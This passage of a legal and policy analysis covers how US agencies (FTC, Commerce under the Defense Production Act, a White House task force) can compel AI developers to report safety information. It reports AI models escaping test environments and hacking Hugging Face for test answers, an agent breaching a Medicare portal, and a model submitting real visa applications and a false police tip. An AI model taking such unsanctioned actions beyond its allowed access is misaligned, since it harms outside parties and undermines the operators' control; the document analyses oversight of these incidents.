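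A practice can be unfair even if the company broke no promise. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency has long used this rule against companies whose weak security let hackers steal customers' data. It could argue that a developer that lets its own models hack other companies is at least as careless. People whose data was stored at those companies could not have protected themselves. But substantial injury may be hard to show, because OpenAI's models took test answers from Hugging Face, and taking them probably did consumers little direct harm.

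The FTC can therefore investigate unreleased models only indirectly, through records that help show a public claim was false or consumers were at risk. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress has not settled when a claim about an AI system's safety becomes deceptive, which leaves the FTC a lot of discretion. Ferguson told senators in April that the agency should police deceptive claims about AI but not become an "all-purpose AI regulator", according to Koenig (2026) in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*.

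### The Media Matters case and the retaliation defense

A company can also argue that the FTC is punishing it for its speech. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the news media, persuaded a court in 2025 that Ferguson's FTC had probably done this by sending it a CID.

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that advertisements on X appeared next to antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and the Republican attorneys general of Texas and Missouri sent the group civil investigative demands (CIDs). Federal judges blocked both as likely retaliation. In November 2024 Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, spoke of standing up to "the radical left" and investigating advertiser boycotts. Ten days later Trump named him chair. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page CID. Its demands included the group's methods for evaluating news sources and its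 communications with organizations that rate websites for misinformation.

Media Matters sued the FTC in June. The FTC argued that the group had to wait until the agency tried to enforce the CID, the general rule since a 1927 Supreme Court case. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan disagreed and blocked the CID in August. MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says* reports her finding that the group was likely to prove "retaliatory animus".

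The FTC asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend her order, and on October 23 the court refused, two to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) explains that a group can sue early if a sweeping demand is already harming its speech. Media Matters submitted sworn statements that partners had stopped working with it and that it had dropped a story about the FTC. The majority also noted that the CID lacked the description of the suspected violation that the statute requires. Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*.

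The appeals court never decided the main appeal. On April 13, 2026, its judges "tore into" the FTC's lawyer, according to *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026). Three days later the FTC withdrew the CID, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. It dropped its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, another ratings group, the same day for the same reason. In May the FTC and Media Matters ended the case. The FTC agreed never to send Media Matters a substantially similar CID, according to Media Matters (2026).

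Media Matters believes the FTC gave up to avoid losing, and the timing supports this. But the result is less useful to other recipients than a final ruling would have been. The appeals court had stressed that its decision was preliminary and that the facts were "presumably unique".

### Could an AI developer win on the same ground?

To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, an AI developer would have to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the FTC took action that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the FTC's action. Criticizing the administration or lobbying for AI laws would satisfy the first requirement. The second is harder to prove for a rich company that keeps speaking out. To sue early, the developer would also want evidence of present harm, for example that its researchers had stopped publishing incident reports because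 of the civil investigative demand.

Causation would probably be the hardest thing for a developer to prove. Courts presume that agencies act in good faith, and the FTC could point to break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic announced themselves. Even if Ferguson disliked a company's opinions, the FTC could win by showing it would have sent the same demand anyway. The developer would need evidence like the Media Matters record, such as hostile statements by the officials responsible, or proof that those officials had ignored similar incidents at friendlier companies.

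There is a little evidence of this kind. On September 15 Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His criticism was of the industry, and it was far milder than what he had said before the Media Matters investigation. Meta also disclosed a break-in by one of its models, yet by late October only OpenAI and Anthropic were known to have received demands for documents. That difference is less helpful to a developer because the FTC had said that other organizations would receive demands too.

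Curi writes that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors about disproportionate government scrutiny. The demand for testimony on the day of the investor pitch looks bad, but OpenAI and Anthropic received document demands of similar length on the same day. A judge would probably let the investigation continue, based on the public evidence.

METR might have a better case if the FTC sent it a broad civil investigative demand (CID). It is a nonprofit that publishes research and depends on people being willing to talk to it. A demand for its communications with sources or its unpublished drafts would resemble the one Judge Sooknanan blocked.

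### Ferguson's role at the White House

Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the task force has no statutory authority. It cannot compel testimony itself, but Ferguson brings it that power through the FTC.

A favorable reading is that the administration is coordinating its response. Several parts of the government want to know what went wrong, and an official who works with all of them can prevent duplicate demands. The FTC's investigation began months before Trump named the task force's leaders on October 4. It is also consistent with Ferguson's earlier statement to a House committee that the agency would "address problems as they arise", according to The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*.

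Critics can reply that the President is directing the investigation. The FTC sent its demands ten days after Trump named the task force's leaders and the day before the group was to meet. Curi describes the investigation as one of several steps by the administration to show that it is being firm with AI companies. Trump would not need to give an order, because after *Slaughter* he can fire a commissioner who resists him. Branch expects this influence to appear gradually, in which cases the FTC chooses and how it interprets the law. He points to a policy statement, released days after the ruling, that suggested Section 5 could override some state AI laws, much as the White House wanted.

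Both readings could be partly true. The FTC's choice of further targets would be better evidence than the timing, especially if it investigated similar incidents at companies closer to the President. Who sees the answers would also matter. Ferguson can read them as chair, but the task force's leaders include the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The confidentiality rules allow the FTC to share the answers for law enforcement, which would not obviously cover giving them to the director to help shape AI policy.

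Presidential influence could also help the companies. News of the investigation broke the day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). If a developer later made concessions the President wanted, the FTC could close its investigation without a lawsuit, and the executives' testimony might stay secret unless a congressional committee asked for it.

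## Reporting to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act

The FTC has to connect its demands to consumers or competition, but the Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from companies for national defense. On October 30, 2023, President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 to require AI developers to report on their largest training runs, their safety tests and the protection of their model weights. The Commerce Department began collecting the information in early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule to make reporting quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The President still has the power to demand information under the Act, but that power will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it.

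### What Section 705 allows

The power to require these reports comes from Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the President can obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require any person or company to file reports and keep records. He can also send officials to inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to carrying out the Act, a very loose test. Section 705 also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

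Inspecting premises goes beyond what a congressional committee can do with a subpoena. In principle, an official could visit a developer to see how it separates its test environments from the internet, but the government does not appear to have tried this.

Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industries that matter to the military. Most of its surveys cover topics such as employment, suppliers, finances and research. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America.

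Before using Section 705, officials must define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. These requirements should prevent vague or duplicate demands, but the protection is modest because the administration makes both findings itself. A company could still ask a court to check that officials had made them.

Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. A general sentencing law raises the maximum fine to $200,000 for a company. As with contempt of Congress, the threat of prison matters more than the fine. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena.

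If a company asks for its answers to stay confidential, officials may not publish or disclose them unless the President determines that withholding them is "contrary to the interest of the national defense", according to Pocket Law's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. An official who willfully breaks this rule risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Developers therefore have less reason to fear a leak than they would with a congressional committee, but outside researchers will probably never see the answers.

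### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the same Act against Anthropic, though probably a different part of it. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but Hegseth warned that he could use the Act to make the company provide its technology anyway. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, inferred from press reports that Hegseth meant Title I, which lets the President direct what companies supply and to whom.

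Title I contains two powers. The government regularly uses the milder one to put its orders, including orders for software, ahead of other customers' orders. The stronger one lets the President make a company accept a contract, or allocate goods and services as he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but has seldom used it since.

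Whether the Pentagon could have used the stronger power depends on what it wanted. If it wanted the existing Claude model without Anthropic's contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it sells no unrestricted version. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, it would in effect be ordering a new product. Rozenshtein doubts that the Act clearly allows this. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether the government can make a company build a model that expresses values the company rejects.

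The Pentagon did not carry out the threat, and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under other laws. Rozenshtein points out that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirement "overreach", but a Republican administration that has threatened to use a far more coercive part of the same law would have difficulty arguing that a request for test results goes too far.

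### The first reports

Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The public learned of this three days later from reports such as Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024).

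The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and using deception to evade human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse by users.

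Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, any steps they had taken in response, and other information about safety or risks to national security.

BIS confirmed in September 2024 that it had collected this information. It does not appear to have published the answers or the number of companies that replied, so the only public evidence of what the government learned is the list of subjects it asked about.

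The first reports may have contained fewer test results than the headlines suggested. For most models, the order set an initial threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, the figure that California later used in SB 53. BIS acknowledged that this was more than the computing used to train "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, took about a fifth as much by outside estimates. The tests also had no common standard, so companies' results might have been hard to compare. The survey was probably most useful for learning which larger models the companies were planning.

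### What the proposed rule would have required

The January survey was a single request. To make reporting continuous, as Biden had ordered, BIS proposed a rule on September 11, 2024. It would have applied to two activities:

- training any AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster that can theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and has network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

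The second threshold concerns the machines that make the first possible. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No cluster trains at its full theoretical speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of full speed, the same training would take about 29 days. A company could also reach 10^26 operations by running a smaller cluster for longer. It would then have to report the training but not the cluster.

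In 2024 a cluster of this size would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The chips work about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, and BIS did not specify which precision to use, so a company with 50,000 of them might also have had to report. BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, and that companies had to ignore "sparsity", a shortcut that makes chips look faster by skipping zeros.

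BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The rule covered American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States, so it would not have reached a Chinese developer with no American presence. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, with a threshold a thousand times lower.

### The quarterly timetable

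Companies would have sent BIS a notice by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any covered activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them detailed questions and given them 30 days to answer. A company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. It would have had seven days to respond to any further questions, though it could have asked for more time.

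Suppose a developer decided in March to begin a large training run in August. It would report the plan by April 15. If BIS sent its questions a week later, the developer would answer by May 22, more than two months before training began. But if the developer decided in late April to start in June, its first notice would not be due until July 15, after training had begun.

A company that stopped these activities would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters, so the government would have been less likely to lose track of it between training runs.

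The rule's main advantage over SB 53 was that officials could ask follow-up questions. Their questions had to cover the four subjects in Biden's order but could go beyond them. The rule also applied to training, whether or not the developer planned to sell the model, so it could have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion if training that model had taken more than 10^26 operations.

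If the rule had been in force in 2026, one of the notices would have been due on July 15, the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in. BIS could have responded by asking OpenAI whether any of its models had recently escaped their test environments. OpenAI would have had to answer by mid-August, weeks before Reuters revealed the takeover of the German wiki. Willfully omitting the takeover from that answer would have been a crime.

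This depends on BIS asking a good question. The rule did not require companies to report an incident when it happened, so OpenAI could have waited for the quarterly questions. SB 53, a state law, does require this, so the two would have worked better together than either would alone.

### Is AI safety part of national defense?

Critics of Biden's order argued that he had used a law about military supplies to regulate a civilian technology. The Act defines "national defense" as military and energy production, homeland security, space, the protection of critical infrastructure and some related activities, but does not list AI safety.

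BIS tried to connect each of its questions to military supplies. Manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software, and more capable models could improve these products, so the government needed to know which American companies could build such models. It needed test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on.

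This argument is convincing for reliability and security, but less so for tests of whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, since the results reveal little about whether the defense industry can use the model. BIS argued that the government might need to invest in countering such capabilities. A better justification is that the Act defines homeland security to include efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States.

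The critics also worry that BIS's reasoning could justify demands on most of the economy, because the armed forces use almost every important technology. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". A developer could also argue that courts are skeptical when an administration finds vast new powers in ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court relied on this principle, known as the major questions doctrine, when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

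A court would be unlikely, though, to treat reporting by at most 15 companies as a vast new power. Congress explicitly authorized the President to demand reports, and Biden did not use the order to stop anyone from training or selling a model. The government would probably have won on most of the questions, and was most likely to lose on those furthest from military use.

### Can a survey become a standing duty?

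Developers could also object that Congress authorized temporary industry studies, not permanent supervision. Officials must define the scope of an inquiry before it begins, and a company could argue that BIS left the scope open by reserving the right to ask about subjects that its rule did not list.

The wording of Section 705 mostly favors the government. The President may act "by regulation" and require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", which suggests that Congress expected some duties to continue. Industry studies are only one example of what the section covers. BIS also had a practical reason to repeat its questions, since an annual survey of AI would be out of date before staff finished analyzing it.

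The requirement that no other agency has adequate data could be harder to meet now than in 2024. A developer might argue that California already receives its incident reports, or that the White House has obtained similar information through the reports and early model access it sought in 2026 on other grounds. BIS could answer that California's short incident reports contain nothing about planned training runs, but it would also have to explain what was missing from the White House's information.

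No court ruled on either objection, because Trump revoked the order before anyone had reason to challenge a final rule.

### The burden on companies

BIS estimated that reporting would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two weeks of one person's work every quarter. Even if only five companies had to report, each would need about half of one employee's time.

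The estimate was probably too low. Engineers would have to gather test results and security details, and lawyers would check every answer because a willful omission could be a crime. Seven days is also a short time to answer a technical follow-up question, especially if the agency misunderstood the first reply. But even five times the estimate would be a small expense for a company that can afford 100,000 specialized chips.

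Security was a more serious objection. A database describing how every leading American developer protects its weights would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email account of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, yet BIS proposed that companies send their notices of planned training runs by email. The bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It also invited alternatives to the quarterly schedule.

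One possible compromise would have been to require full answers once a year and a short notice whenever a company planned a new training run or discovered a serious problem. This would have reduced routine paperwork and given the government earlier warning of the most important events.

BIS avoided the delay that the Paperwork Reduction Act can cause the FTC, because it already had a general approval for its industrial surveys and planned to rely on it.

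### The revocation and what remained

The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo anything that hindered AI innovation. Commerce never issued a final rule. Comments on the proposed rule had closed on October 11, 2024, which left the Biden administration 101 days to finish it.

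A final rule would have been harder to remove than the order, because the department would normally have had to propose repealing it and consider public comments. But Congress might soon have canceled it. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can use simple majorities to cancel rules from the last months of the previous one, and Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025.

Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left in force Section 705, which provides the legal power to collect them. BIS could have issued a similar survey the next day if the President had wanted one. A later President could restore the reporting duty without a new law, and a successor could end it again.

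The 2024 answers should still be in the government's files. Congress may be able to get them, even though Section 705 has no explicit exception for congressional committees. In 1975 Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton cited a nearly identical confidentiality clause in export law when he refused to give a House subcommittee companies' reports about the Arab boycott of Israel. He handed over the reports after the subcommittee voted to hold him in contempt. The Democrats who take over the committees in January 2027 could try the same approach, though the plans in those answers would be three years old.

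### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress has never made most of the Defense Production Act permanent. It has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Renewals used to last years, but recent ones have lasted months.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Congress renewed the Act in the annual defense bill. | September 30, 2025 |
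| October 2025 | The Act lapsed during a government shutdown. | None |
| November 2025 | Congress revived it in a stopgap spending law. | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | Congress extended it in the annual defense bill. | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it in another stopgap law. | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), alongside provisions on grain inspection and passport fees. The Senate passed the stopgap law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress does not appear to have passed another extension by December 5.

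Four provisions of the Act are permanent, including the one on reviewing foreign investments, but Section 705 can expire. A lapse would therefore have disrupted the quarterly reports. If Biden's rule had been in force in 2025, the October 15 notice would have been due during the lapse, and a developer could have argued that it was not required to report.

Section 705 gives the President his power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government could have replied that these words would be pointless if the power ended on the same day as the rest of the Act. The developer could have answered that Section 705 itself expires under the sunset clause, and that an expired section cannot extend itself. A court might have taken a middle position and let the government investigate earlier violations for two years but not demand new reports. No court seems to have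 settled the question.

Another part of the sunset clause protects any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" before the Act expires, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. This part would probably not help the government, because companies do not "enter into" a duty that a regulation imposes on them.

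Trump has his own reason to want the Act renewed. In September 2026, he cited it as one of the laws that already let the government deal with threats from AI (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. By August the Senate had no matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, proposed attaching H.R. 7688 to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, proposed a plain extension to 2031 instead.

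H.R. 7688 would leave the President's power to demand information largely intact. It would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for anyone who refuses a demand and for officials who disclose confidential answers. It would also stop the President from using the information to obtain sensitive personal data. This could complicate a demand for a developer's raw logs if they contained users' private conversations, but it would not affect most questions about safety tests or training runs.

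The bill would restrict Title I more, letting the President use its priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Carrying out Hegseth's threat against Anthropic might then have required a formal declaration, although a President can declare a national emergency on his own.

It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the interagency committee that oversees the Act. The subcommittee would study how AI and other technologies affect national defense, but developers would not have to report to it.

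Congress could use the renewal to write a reporting duty for frontier developers into the Act. The duty would then no longer depend on an executive order that a new President could revoke on his first day. If Congress passes another short extension in December, the Democratic majorities will negotiate the next renewal in 2027. Trump could veto a bill with this duty, but he would also be vetoing the renewal of a law he wants to keep.

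## The White House's 2026 demands for incident reports and early model access

President Trump ended Biden's reporting duty in January 2025, but by the summer of 2026 his administration wanted much of the same information. Between June and December it asked AI developers to let the government test new models before release, to report incidents immediately and to hire outside auditors. It did not use Section 705 to get the information. Developers could in theory decline, but in June the Commerce Department had used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

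### A voluntary framework for early access

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for examining models before release. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their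 hacking abilities.

Trump cited no particular statute in the order, only his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Under one clause, the framework does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer that declined to take part would break no law. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a skeptical heise online article, described the developers as "voluntold". Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including Commerce's power over exports.

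Officials can learn more from early access than from a written report, because they can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's. But the framework only concerns hacking, and the 30 days are counted back from a planned release. Models kept only for internal use have no release date, so the framework probably wouldn't cover them.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer, and that the new framework could leave similar gaps if companies decline to join. It also predicts that companies that join will face more probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results.

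### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (Day 2026, *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI*). The company probably had no reliable way to check which users were foreign nationals.

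Commerce normally imposes such controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving the technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so Anthropic could not safely ignore the restriction.

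Anthropic might have argued that the law did not reach this far. Its customers use the models over the internet without receiving the weights, and Commerce has generally treated remote use of software differently from receiving a copy. But a lawsuit would have been difficult because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 law from the usual statute for challenging agencies in court. Anthropic would have needed a constitutional claim or proof that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers.

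The administration and its critics disagreed about the motive for the export controls. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the restrictions surprised analysts and technology experts. The official's explanation is plausible for models that are good at hacking, but outsiders could not easily check it, and the Pentagon had been fighting with Anthropic since February.

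Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after 19 days. Little is publicly known about what it told or promised the government in the meantime.

### Why companies rarely refuse

Other developers could learn from the episode without knowing the motive. They sell their models around the world and employ many foreign researchers, so a restriction on foreign nationals can disrupt both sales and research. A developer that joins the framework can plan for a delay of at most 30 days, while one under export controls doesn't know when they will end.

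OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, even though the June order expressly disclaims one. The label seems fair for the largest developers, but a true licensing system would include published criteria and a way to appeal.

The government is also a large customer, and it can usually stop buying from a company much more easily than it can prosecute one. A company in a public dispute can also lose other business, since Pentagon contractors may avoid a supplier the Pentagon distrusts. Developers had already seen a disagreement over contract terms escalate into Anthropic's supply-chain designation.

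Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, explicitly threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Anthropic has warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to licensing restrictions and even visa actions against its staff, according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*.

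The companies also have some bargaining power. The administration wants American models to lead the world, and its agencies want to use them to defend government networks. Taking a leading model off the market works against both goals, which may help explain why the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. The threat to do so is probably more credible against one company than against all of them at once.

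### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and supervision by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) summarized the terms for companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

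The accord has no legal force, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, have not signed it, and the government has not publicly penalized them for this. A company that signed and then withdrew might have more to fear, because it would be publicly breaking a promise to the President.

On December 3 the White House and the six companies set deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

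Deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. But auditors normally report to the company that hires them, and the companies have not publicly promised to give the government or the public the full findings. The accord could therefore produce much better information about frontier models without giving outsiders much of it.

### Twenty visa applications and a demand for reports

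In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. The incidents occurred in May and August. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government.

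Within days, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI developers to report such incidents immediately and fix any harm. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, and Michael. The four warned that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

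The leaders do not appear to have cited a law that requires these reports, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) states that no federal law clearly does. The warning also specified no penalty, so a company had to guess whether failing to report would lead to a complaint or another export restriction.

It is also unclear whether "immediately" means immediately after an incident or after its discovery. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Anthropic could not have reported the tip before finding it, but a deadline that runs from discovery would excuse most of the delay and give companies less reason to look for incidents quickly.

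Developers have also held back reports while they investigate. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A fixed reporting deadline and a named government contact would have helped.

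At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In mid-November he was still working on it with the companies. The task force has not published how many reports it has received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the October demand obtained anything that companies would not have volunteered.

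### A better definition without a duty

The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. This guidance supplies the definition that the October demand lacked. In a "super intelligence control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

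This definition is much broader than the one in California's SB 53, which usually requires that someone has already suffered harm. The visa applications and the Hugging Face break-in would probably both meet the broader definition. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, since they are closer to ordinary hacking. The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. Hoefer argues that near-misses are valuable because they can show which safeguards fail repeatedly.

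Companies that follow the guidance would keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, investigate the cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. These records would be very useful to investigators and to anyone suing the company. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what engineers knew and when.

### The offer to limit liability

The administration's message about liability changed within weeks. In mid-October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described an administration that had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In mid-November, the task force advised federal agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents.

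The fullest public account is *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of Emergent, a software company. It reports that officials at a closed White House meeting thought the existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information. Newsroom America lists a think tank's update on the task force's liability recommendations.

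Offering leniency makes sense. Anthropic had reported its own model's visa applications, and the public response was a warning to the whole industry. Other companies might have concluded it was safer to say nothing.

But the protection is weak, because the task force can only advise agencies. It cannot change the law or stop private lawsuits or state investigations. The federal government generally has five years to seek civil penalties. If a company reports an incident in January 2027 on the day it happens, an agency could still sue in January 2032, three years into the next President's term. The company could argue that it had relied on a promise of leniency, but courts seldom hold the government to informal promises.

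Ferguson attended the November meeting, and his two jobs add to the risk because a company that reports to the task force is also giving information to the head of an agency that may be investigating it.

Congress offered stronger protection in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The law requires companies to report attacks and bars regulators from using information they obtained only through those reports to take action against the company. It also keeps the reports out of evidence in court. A similar law for AI would give developers a stronger reason to be candid than 12 months of advice.

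### The administration's case

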